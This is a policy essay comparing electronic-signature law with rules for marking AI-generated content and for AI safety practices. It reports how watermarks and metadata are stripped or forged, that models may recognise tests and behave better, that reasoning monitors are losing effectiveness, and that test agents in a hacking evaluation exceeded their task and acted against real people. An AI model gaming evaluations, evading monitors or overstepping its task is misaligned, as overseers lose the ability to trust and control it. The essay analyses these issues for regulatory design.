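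Someone who signs a contract wants the other party to find the signature, but someone passing off an AI-generated photograph as real wants to remove the mark that identifies it. Without the mark, the fake looks genuine, because people don't distrust an unmarked photograph the way they distrust an unsigned contract. A shared format therefore helps less with marks than it did with signatures.

### Signed metadata

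Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as when a photograph was taken. The leading metadata format for recording a file's origin is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

1. **Statement.** The generator writes a short record, called a manifest, saying that AI made the image, which company's system did so, and when.
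2. **Hash.** It computes a hash of the image and adds it to the manifest, so that nobody can attach the manifest to another picture unnoticed.
3. **Signature.** It signs the manifest with the company's private key and attaches the company's certificate.
4. **Check.** Software on a platform or a reader's computer verifies the signature and the hash. It then looks for the certificate's issuer on the C2PA trust list.

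This also uses public-key infrastructure, but the signer is a company and Leo's name need not appear. The trust list serves the same purpose as the EU's trusted lists for signatures, but the coalition maintains it and it has no legal force.

Anyone can remove this kind of mark by taking a screenshot, which creates a new file without the metadata. Many platforms have also discarded metadata when compressing uploads. Forging the mark is much harder, because the forger needs a company's private key or a way to make genuine software sign something false. In September 2025 a photographer showed that a Nikon camera would sign a picture it had not taken if he blended it into a multiple exposure. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates.

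### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. In a simple version, the generator follows a secret pattern to make half of an image's pixels one step brighter, on a scale of 255, and the other half one step darker, a change too small to see. The detector uses the same pattern to compare the average brightness of the two groups.

If pixel brightness typically varies by 50 steps, chance alone will make the averages differ by about 0.1 in an unmarked image of a million pixels. The watermark makes them differ by 2, which is unmistakable. In a cropped fragment of 10,000 pixels, chance produces differences of about 1, so a difference of 2 is weak evidence of a watermark. Commercial watermarks are more sophisticated and survive more editing, but they also need enough material to be detected.

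Text offers much less room for a watermark. A text generator can secretly favour half of its vocabulary, so that 60% of its words come from that half instead of the usual 50%. In 1,000 words, that half's share of ordinary text varies by only about 1.6 percentage points, so the extra ten points stand out. In 200 words it varies by about 3.5 points, and a detector would sometimes wrongly flag human writing as generated.

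Watermarks are also easier to forge than signed metadata. *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes feeding a real photograph into a generator that returns it unaltered except for a watermark. A politician could do this to make an embarrassing real photograph look fake. The committee also noted that screenshots, compression and ordinary editing programs can remove watermarks relatively easily.

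Anyone can check a digital signature without being able to forge one, but with most watermarks, a person who knows the secret pattern can also remove it or add it to a real photograph. Companies therefore tend to keep their watermark detectors on their own servers, and people who want to check an image have to ask the company.

### What early tests found

In 2025 Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig of Maastricht University examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found adequate machine-readable marks in only 38% of them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. That year the news site Indicator made 516 test posts of AI-generated content on several large platforms, and the platforms labelled about 30% of the posts correctly.

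These tests show how little voluntary commitments had achieved, since the owners of several of the platforms belonged to the coalition behind C2PA. The tests took place before the European and Californian duties began, so they cannot show whether the laws work.

In a late 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the winning team removed about 95% of the invisible watermarks from images while keeping their quality high. The contestants were experts trying to destroy the marks, so the result is weak evidence of how well watermarks survive ordinary cropping or compression.

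### The EU requires a result and suggests a method

Article 50(2) of the AI Act is a performance rule. Companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, and their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply.

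The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) asks companies to mark content with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, on the grounds that no single technique can currently meet all four requirements for most content. Plain text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata, and very short text needs no mark.

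Companies that sign the code must also provide a free detector. They may restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because its results can mislead.

The code lists what a mark should withstand, including cropping, compression, screenshots, translation, and printing and scanning. It calls for low error rates but gives no number, and until recognised tests exist, companies may use their own. A company can therefore know which techniques to install without knowing how well they have to work. Signature standards also specified formats early, but software can run a yes-or-no check on whether a signature is valid, whereas a watermark detector always makes some mistakes.

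A company may use a different technique, even a single one, if it can prove to the authorities that the technique performs at least as well. This resembles the presumption of conformity, although the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a set of questions and answers, says that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep to the code. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* (2026) reports that the Commission and the member states' AI Board have endorsed the code as an adequate way to comply.

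Companies have been more willing to sign this code than the one for general-purpose models. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Meta, which had refused to sign the earlier code. Meta still warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026).

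### China fixes the label and the metadata

China chose a prescriptive rule. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes the Measures and mandatory national standard that the internet regulator released together in March 2025. Both took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's rule.

The Measures require both visible and hidden labels, and the standard fixes the form of each. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025) explains that a company may insert the letters "AI" as text or a superscript, or signal them by voice or rhythm. The rhythm is Morse code for the two letters. Text on an image must be at least 5% of the shorter side in height.

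The standard names the metadata field for the hidden label and specifies its contents. The field records whether AI made the content, which company produced it, and a reference number for the item. It also has space for the distributing platform to add its own name and number. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the full text. The law firm DS Avocats lists hashes and digital signatures among the standard's protections against tampering.

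Platforms have to read these labels. AGORA's translation of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* sets out three notices. If the metadata shows that an item is AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers so. If there is no such metadata but the user declares that the item is AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it may be. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the item as suspected AI-generated content. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain evidence, and neither the European code nor the Californian law has an equivalent.

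### California relies on recognised standards

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 required the makers of large AI generators to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, but did not say which kind. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the Act's start date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms from January 2027. Those duties covered only marks that followed "widely adopted specifications", so a maker could comply by using a mark that no platform had to read. Senator Becker, who wrote the next amendment, pointed out this gap.

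That amendment, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect at once. It requires the hidden mark to follow or work with widely recognised industry standards (CalMatters, 2026). The legislature also declared that laws in this field should be "adaptive and technologically agnostic". The law names no standard, so which one counts depends on what the market adopts. For metadata that is probably C2PA, but it is not yet clear which watermark, if any, would qualify.

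SB 1000 also removed the threshold of a million monthly users, which brought many small developers under the Act without a transition period. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) adds that developers no longer have to offer users a visible label. A consumer group objected that visible labels are the easiest for people to notice. The bill's author worried that they would lead people to assume anything unlabeled was authentic.

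Marking can also do harm. Disability Rights California told the Assembly committee that some people who cannot speak use AI voices, and that a mark could present their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability. Lawmakers exempted systems designed mainly as assistive technology until January 2029.

The table compares the three sets of rules as they stand in December 2026.

| | EU | China | California |
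|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Images, audio, video, text | Images, audio, video, text | Images, audio, video |
| Mark | Any that meets four requirements; the code suggests signed metadata plus a watermark | Visible label and fixed metadata fields | Hidden mark that fits recognised industry standards |
| Start for new systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 for large providers, 30 September for small ones |
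| Extra time for existing systems | Until 2 December 2026 | None | None |
| Platforms | Encouraged to keep metadata | Must check metadata and show a notice | Must detect, show and keep standard marks from 1 January 2027 |

### One image under three laws

Leo downloads his picture of the flooded metro station and posts it on a large social platform as if it were real. A stranger takes a screenshot and reposts it.

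In the EU, the generator has probably added signed metadata and a watermark. This information may not reach viewers once Leo uploads the file, because Article 50(2) places no duty on the platform. The code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deceptive images as one measure the largest platforms can take against serious risks, but lets them choose whether to use it. Leo has no duty to label the picture either, since the AI Act's rule on deepfakes does not cover purely private use. The watermark may survive the screenshot, but a viewer has to suspect the picture and then guess which company's detector to try.

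When Leo first posts his file, a Chinese platform has to read its metadata and show a notice. The screenshot loses the metadata but keeps the visible label, unless the stranger crops it out, which the Measures forbid. The platform then depends on the stranger's honesty or on its own software for spotting AI images. It would also depend on these for a picture from a foreign generator that doesn't use the Chinese metadata fields. Leo can also obtain a version without a visible label if he accepts responsibility for labelling it.

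From January, a large platform in California will have to detect the signed metadata in Leo's file, tell viewers which system made the picture, and not knowingly strip the data. AB 2713, a September law, put these duties in their current form (text at CalMatters, 2026). The screenshot is again a problem because it lacks the signed metadata. It may still carry the watermark, but the platform can ignore any mark that does not fit a widely adopted specification, and the leading watermarks are companies' own technology.

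The three chains may never begin if Leo runs a freely downloadable model on his own computer and deletes the code that adds the marks. From January, California will make this less convenient by barring websites that offer AI models for download from knowingly supplying ones that leave out the required marks.

China therefore has the most complete chain on paper, because the companies that write the label and the platforms that read it must use the same fixed fields. California reached a similar arrangement after two corrections. The EU has the most detailed guidance on making marks but the weakest rule on reading them. This is surprising, because its signature law succeeded largely by requiring public offices to accept foreign signatures.

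### Are the signature problems returning?

Separate systems have returned, mainly for watermarks. Each company has its own watermark and detector, much like the isolated certificate systems that the Commission found in 2006. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that interoperability standards exist only for signed metadata, and give signatories until 2 February 2027 to connect their watermark detectors. A company can adopt a common way of querying other companies' detectors, join a shared detector, add a public signpost to its content showing which detector to use, or propose something comparable.

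The signpost works like the issuer's name in Éva's certificate, which showed the software in Lisbon where to look. But a forger can look for the signpost too, so the code requires that the signpost not weaken the watermark. Allowing several solutions may also produce incompatible networks, as happened when European countries wrote their own rules on time stamps.

Marking rules are partly aligned across borders. In the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the EU working group on marking called the European rules "aligned" with California's. California requires the mark to include the system's name and version and a unique identifier, while the European code only encourages similar details, so a generator that follows California's list can probably use the same metadata in both places. Some companies are applying one practice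 everywhere, as Anthropic had begun to do by August, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026). China requires different metadata fields, but a file can hold both sets, so complying twice is mostly an added expense.

Lists controlled by vendors have also returned. Companies decide who is on the C2PA trust list, as browser makers decide whose website certificates they accept. A small developer that is not on the list can still sign its images, but readers' software may report an unknown signer. The EU's signature lists came with audits, a supervisor and a duty to recognise whoever was listed, but the marking rules provide none of these. Watermarks depend on vendors even more. Google promotes its own watermark, SynthID, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, wrote that the company was partnering with Apple,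 Nvidia, OpenAI and others. That may spare people from trying several detectors, but it would make them rely on Google's technology.

The code guards against the loss of evidence when a vendor closes, a danger that American signature law does not address. A company that retires its detector must replace it with one that still recognises old marks. If it stops providing a detector altogether, it must give the old one to the authorities. This protects the evidence better than ESIGN does, but the public may no longer be able to check old images itself.

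Lock-in to one format is possible, though so far it has been much milder than in Korea. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that the European code does not name C2PA, but that no other technology meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. A rival would have to prove that it performs as well, and there is no agreed test for that yet. California's preference for widely adopted specifications also helps whichever format is already ahead. But C2PA is an open specification that any developer can implement, and no regulator has made people use one company's product. The Commission also plans to review the code at least every two years.

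China runs a greater risk of being stuck with an old format, because changing the fields means revising a national standard and then the software of every generator and platform. The simplicity of the fields reduces that risk, since they are a few lines of text and adding a new one is much easier than replacing millions of certificates.

Like electronic signatures, signed metadata will need new algorithms. Companies have a reason to put new time stamps on their old contracts, but hardly anyone has a reason to do that for millions of old pictures on social media. If somebody learns to forge the signatures in this metadata, a platform may have to stop trusting those on old images, including the genuine ones.

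## When should an AI safety rule name the method?

An AI safety rule should name the method when products from different companies have to work together, or when specialists know a method that works and can replace it quickly. Few AI safety practices are that well understood yet. The signature cases suggest that regulators should fix the format of incident reports and signed metadata now, and set a named minimum for protecting models against theft. Developers should still choose their own danger tests and safety arguments, with outsiders checking their work closely.

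### Five questions from the signature cases

A legislator who is deciding whether to name a method can start with these questions.

1. **Must products from different makers work together?** If so, somebody has to fix a common format. Austria's and Romania's rules on time stamps contradicted each other, while common file formats and lists of issuers let a Lisbon office check a Hungarian signature. Only the parts that the two sides exchanged had to match.

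2. **Can anyone measure the result with a test that is hard to game?** Software can tell at once whether a signed text has changed, so New Zealand could require that result and name no technology. Nobody had such a check for the security of a chip, and certification missed Estonia's weak keys. When a result is hard to measure, naming a method is tempting, but it helps only if somebody knows that the method works.

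3. **Do methods change faster than people can change the rule?** India's parliament took eight years to admit other signing methods. Germany's yearly list of algorithms dropped SHA-1 long before anyone broke it. So the answer depends on who can amend the rule as well as on the technology.

4. **Would one shared flaw harm everyone?** One faulty software library weakened hundreds of thousands of Estonian identity cards, and a second algorithm on the cards made the repair possible. Naming one method invites this kind of failure. Leaving the method open does not rule it out, since no statute had told card makers to use that library.

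5. **Is an optional presumption of conformity enough?** European public offices had to accept the listed signature formats, but a signer could use another one if her provider's country offered a free way to check it. That gave people certainty without closing the market. A presumption needs a finished standard, though, and where the Commission listed none, countries filled the gaps differently.

The need for products to work together can be enough to justify naming a format. The remaining questions help rule-makers decide how much to name, in which legal instrument, and whether to make it compulsory.

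### How far does the comparison hold?

Utah's lack of users is a poor guide to whether companies would adopt a safety method named in a rule, because they would have no choice. Signature laws mostly give people an option, and those who ignored Utah's lost nothing, but a developer who ignores a safety rule may be fined. Korea is a better guide because a regulator there made one kind of certificate compulsory. The problems there were slow revision and dependence on a few suppliers.

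The difference between offers and demands also makes a presumption of conformity more useful to Marta than a presumption was to most people signing contracts, because a wrong guess about what the law requires can cost her 3% of her turnover. But a signature presumption settles who has to prove what between two parties, whereas Marta's protects her company against a regulator. If the standard behind it is weak, the harm falls on rejected job applicants, who probably had no part in writing it.

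The purpose of a signature was also clear long before computers. Courts had spent centuries looking for the signer's identity, her intention and her acceptance of the text. People agree less on what makes an AI model safe enough. It still makes sense to ask whether anyone can measure the result, but for AI the answer will often be no, because people disagree about what the result should be. The question about speed has to cover how fast dangers change as well as methods, since a rule could name a sound precaution against a risk that has become minor. This objection doesn't affect the questions about working together and shared flaws. It also doesn't apply to some AI rules, because people can agree on whether a thief copied a model or a company filed its report.

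A more serious problem with the comparison is that AI can harm outsiders. American signature law could leave the method to the parties because a company that saved money on identity checks risked losing its own contract, but a developer that saves money on safety may pass the risk to people who have never heard of the company. Electronic signatures also harmed a few outsiders, such as the Koreans in whose names thieves obtained certificates, but this was unusual. An optional presumption is therefore enough only if someone independent checks any other methods companies use.

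When a single exposed model could harm outsiders, a shared method can even be safer than a variety of methods. Suppose that ten companies each guard a dangerous model, and that any method of protection has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If all ten use the same method, there is a 5% chance that every model is exposed. If they use ten methods with unrelated flaws, there is practically no chance that all ten models are exposed, but the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

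Variety was good for identity cards because the damage grew with the number of weak cards. If one stolen model is enough for a catastrophe, variety between companies makes things worse, but variety within each company still helps. If all ten companies used the same two methods, and a thief had to defeat both, the chance of any exposure would fall to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. That figure assumes that the two methods have nothing in common, and Estonia's case shows how hard it can be to spot a shared part in a supply chain.

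### Principles, rules or plans?

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, asked the broader question of how specific each requirement for the most capable AI models should be. Requirements can range from a principle such as "AI systems should be safe and secure" to a rule that prescribes a testing protocol. They argue that a requirement should be very specific only if people understand the risk well and know what behaviour reduces it. Specific rules also become more attractive when legal certainty matters a lot or companies' interests diverge from the public's. They think the detail should come from a body that has the expertise, can revise the text quickly, shares the public's aims and can be overseen.

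They applied these criteria to nine safety practices. They advised beginning mostly with principles, supervising developers closely, building expertise in government, and moving towards rules as good practice becomes clear. Their criteria leave out whether products have to work together and whether a shared flaw would spread, probably because most of the nine practices happen within a single company.

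Their division into principles and rules also obscures a useful option: legislators can impose a firm duty without prescribing the method. For example, a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release is a specific rule by their definition, but it doesn't name a test.

Schuett and colleagues say their advice depends on several assumptions. One is that developers can cope with uncertainty because only a few rich companies build the most capable models. This may be true of OpenAI, but not of Marta or the small developers whom California's marking law now covers. Another is that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed instructions.

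The history of nuclear power partly supports that assumption. American regulators started with detailed requirements, which many thought too burdensome and which did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. From the 1990s they moved towards principles. Unlike AI regulators, they had even begun with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, prefer management rules and think AI will always need them. AI products differ so much, and change so often, that no regulator can write one set of instructions for all of them. They point out that if a rule tries to prevent discrimination by banning race as an input, software can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban could stop developers from detecting the problem. Under a management rule, the company has to look for such problems,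 write procedures against them, check whether the procedures work, and revise them.

Some evidence from other industries supports rules that make companies plan for safety. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that made factories plan how to prevent it, and illnesses from food fell after producers had to write safety plans. But food companies know most of the ways their products make people ill, and an inspector can test juice for bacteria, whereas an AI developer may have to plan for dangers that nobody has measured.

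Coglianese and Crum accept that companies may "go through the motions", so they want outside audits. They also allow prescriptive rules for narrow, well-understood problems. A regulation might require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when a user asks how to harm himself. An inspector can check that easily, and the right response is unlikely to change much from year to year.

Advocates of legal restraint would write fewer rules of any kind. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that mistakes in early laws become hard to remove because companies build their businesses around them. They cite the computing-power thresholds meant to single out the largest models, which more and more models will exceed. They also doubt the value of required paperwork, noting that an American environmental impact statement can cost $250,000 to $2 million and that the government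 has little information on whether the benefits are worth it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson adds that such laws tend to protect large companies. For example, the small social network Bluesky left Mississippi rather than comply with the state's age-verification law.

They would rely mainly on the general law of negligence, defamation and defective products, with courts adapting it case by case. The history of electronic signatures supports this approach, since English courts could accept them without a statute and Utah legislated for a market that never appeared. But courts usually act after the harm. The workers in the Texas staffing case were inconvenienced by waiting years for a ruling on where they could sue. A court cannot undo an accident that kills hundreds of people, and the developer may not have enough assets to pay the damages.

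Dickinson and Frazier would accept narrow laws against new, large-scale risks if the laws expire unless renewed, take effect only when the authorities can enforce them, and include a review of whether they worked. If a whole law has an expiry date, its protection could end just because legislators cannot agree to renew it. It makes more sense to put the expiry date on the named method, as Germany did with algorithms, and let the duty continue.

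Technology-neutral wording also has critics. Dickinson and Frazier quote the legal scholar Brad Greenberg, who wrote in 2016 that neutrality had been a "blunt tool" in copyright law. He argued that it seemed to protect the law from becoming outdated but often left it "too general to be adequately tailored to new technologies". The American copyright statute covers works in any medium "now known or later developed", and courts still struggle to apply it to AI. The AI Act's demand for "appropriate" accuracy could have the same problem. It may outlast every algorithm now in use without giving Marta a way to know whether her error rate is acceptable. Greenberg's criticism is a good reason to add detail somewhere, though not necessarily in the statute.

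### How quickly a named test can lose its meaning

SWE-bench Verified measures programming ability by giving a model the code of an open-source project and a description of a fault to repair. Automated tests then check whether the repair works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI had kept 500 of them. It soon became a standard measure that companies reported when they released a model.

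Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped using it. Engineers had examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct repairs. One required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. The defective problems make up about 16% of the whole test, more than the 5–10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI's page on the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed".

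Models had also seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI probed one of its own models, one of Anthropic's and one of Google's, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their original repairs. Google's model did so when given only a problem's ID. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the test for Epoch AI, rated the risk of this contamination as high and noted that the test covers only simple repairs in familiar projects.

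Even a pass obtained without cheating can mislead. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review AI-written repairs that had passed, and they would have rejected many. The sample was small and covered only 95 of the 500 problems, but these reviewers decide what goes into those projects.

Suppose a 2024 law had required extra safeguards for any model that solved 90% of the problems. Because about a sixth of the problems were defective, the models most likely to reach 90% would have been those that had seen the answers. The law would also have had to specify the test conditions. When Epoch AI upgraded the tools and limits it gives models in February 2026, their scores rose significantly.

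An outdated set-up matters even more in a test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, because it would make a model look safer than it is. Companies want low scores on these tests, unlike on programming tests, so the likely way to cheat is to make little effort to bring out what the model can do. Answers memorized from training would exaggerate the danger, which is the safer mistake.

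A model may also detect that it is being tested and might then behave better than usual, which would make its good behaviour weaker evidence of how it will act in ordinary use. Signature software does not have this problem, since a forged signature fails the check whether or not the forger expected one.

Methods of supervising AI are ageing too. Companies often use one AI model to read another's actions and written reasoning and to stop it before it does harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let such monitors work are weakening. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found some of them weakening "faster than we anticipated". AISI had warned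 about this only in May. A rule that named reading a model's reasoning as the approved way to supervise it might already be losing its value.

AISI's own test methods changed within about two months. In August it reported that AI agents in a hacking test had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reassessed their design. By the start of October it could resume most of its testing. If a statute had prescribed the original set-up, AISI would have had to break the law to avoid repeating the danger.

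Shared tests are still useful for a while. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress at first, and anyone could use it to compare models. A regulator could list tests with an end date, as Germany listed algorithms, and keep some problems secret so that models cannot learn the answers. But then a developer cannot know in advance exactly what its model must pass.

### Five AI rules

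The table applies the five questions to five kinds of AI rule. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| Rule | Must products work together? | Can a test that is hard to game measure the result? | Do methods change faster than the rule? | Would a shared flaw harm everyone? | Is a presumption enough? | Verdict |
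|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance formats | Yes | Yes for signed metadata, roughly for watermarks | Slowly for metadata, quickly for watermarks | Yes, if someone can forge the signatures | No, since platforms must be able to read the mark | Name the metadata format, leave watermarks open |
| Incident-report formats | Yes, since officials must compare reports | Yes, for completeness | No | Hardly | No | Name the form |
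| Protection of model weights | No | Partly, by trying to steal them | Some do | Yes, but one weak company may be enough | Yes, above a compulsory minimum | Name the minimum |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Only to compare results | No | Yes | Yes, if all tests miss the same danger | Not yet | Require testing, name no test |
| Safety cases and risk plans | No | No | Yes | Yes, if everyone copies one template | Not yet | Name the contents, require audits |

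**Provenance formats.** Signed metadata is the AI counterpart of a signature format, because a platform can show it to viewers only if the platform's software can read it. Schuett and colleagues also thought marking rules could be fairly specific, because C2PA and similar standards already existed.

A regulator should list at least one open format, give each version an end date, and require large platforms to read the listed formats. The duty to read is essential because platforms might otherwise ignore the formats, as browser makers ignored Europe's qualified website certificates even though the lists of issuers were public. A presumption alone would not be enough, because a company could prove that its own format was excellent and still produce marks that nobody else's software understood. A company could use a different format if it also gave platforms a free way to read it, as the EU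 required for unusual signature formats.

Watermarks change quickly, and experts can still remove most of them, so a performance rule suits them better. It could set a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of detection after ordinary edits, both of which the European code of practice leaves out. Requiring a named metadata format would mainly help honest people show where their pictures came from, because Leo could still remove the metadata by taking a screenshot of his fake flood.

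The case for naming the method is clearest for incident reports, although a report is not itself a safety measure. California's and New York's laws set deadlines for reports, but officials can only spot a pattern across companies if the reports contain the same information. Schuett and colleagues thought reporting rules could already be quite specific, since governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to reveal as little as possible.

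Most importantly, an AI incident form should require the name and version of the underlying model and of any important component from another supplier. Estonia's government missed the 2017 warning about its own ID cards because the memo did not name the maker of the faulty library. Without these details, a hospital may not learn that its software contains the same model as a chatbot that failed last week.

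Coglianese and Crum suggest following a related system in aviation, which lets anyone anonymously report dangerous behaviour by pilots. They think a central, compulsory database for AI would help companies and regulators see whether separate incidents have a common cause. The form needs a free-text field so that people can report new kinds of failure. A regulator should issue the form, because a legislature would be slow to add new fields. Companies should have to use it, since the public gains nothing extra from a report in a different format.

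**Model weights.** Anyone who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it for a fraction of what it cost to train. Different companies' products do not have to work together here, so the best argument for naming a method does not apply. A test in which hired hackers try to steal the weights can reveal bad protection, but a foreign intelligence agency might succeed even if the hackers fail.

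Schuett and colleagues placed weight security in the middle of their range. Good security depends on the details of each company's systems, but national security experts know a lot about determined attackers and have already written fairly detailed guidance. Their knowledge justifies a rule that names minimum measures, which might include encrypted storage, a short list of people with access, and approval by two people before anyone copies the weights. No company should be able to opt out of these measures, because one careless company could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

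The minimum should require several unrelated layers of protection without naming an encryption algorithm. It can instead refer to a list of algorithms that specialists maintain. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are a good reason to make algorithms easy to replace. Above this minimum, a standard with a presumption of conformity would let companies use better methods, provided that an independent team tests them.

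Legislators should require dangerous-capability evaluations but not choose the tests. SWE-bench Verified lasted eighteen months, and it measured something much easier to define than the ability to help with a biological weapon. A presumption of conformity would be harmful at present, because a developer could pass an approved test that had stopped working and face no further questions. Certified chips were wrongly trusted in the same way.

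Without naming a test, the law can still list the dangers that a developer must examine, require testing before release and after major changes, and make the developer disclose which tools it gave the model and how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities. It can also give outside testers access to the model. Schuett and colleagues suggest a similar outline but warn that a developer's own staff usually know best how to get the most out of its model. A government institute therefore needs the developer's help as well as its own secret tests. When several institutes find that a test predicts real behaviour, a regulator could put it on a list for a year or two.

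**Safety cases and risk plans.** A risk plan describes what a company will do about future models, while a safety case is an argument that a particular model is safe enough to release. A management rule suits both, because there is no approved method for making such an argument. The rule can still require a safety case to explain what could go wrong, what evidence shows that it will not, which tests the model may have recognised as tests, and what would make the company withdraw the model. It should not impose a template for the reasoning, because every company might then overlook the same danger.

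It is hard to get companies to write honest documents. Under California's law, a company can limit its obligations by promising little. Schuett and colleagues want regulators to be able to correct inadequate practices, and suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Coglianese and Crum give an example of what an outside reader might add. In 2018 a self-driving car in Arizona detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it killed her, but could not classify her. They think that a reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. Nobody can know whether that would have saved her, but a company in a hurry may not ask itself whether it needs more testing.

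Audits need competent auditors, and the European signature market had too few whom supervisors trusted. A legislature could require developers to submit safety cases now, and let the regulator block releases over weak ones once it has enough staff who can judge them. This borrows the conditional start that Dickinson and Frazier recommend, but applies it only to the power to block releases. In the meantime, the regulator would learn from the early safety cases while it hired, and developers would have to write down their reasons for thinking their systems are safe.
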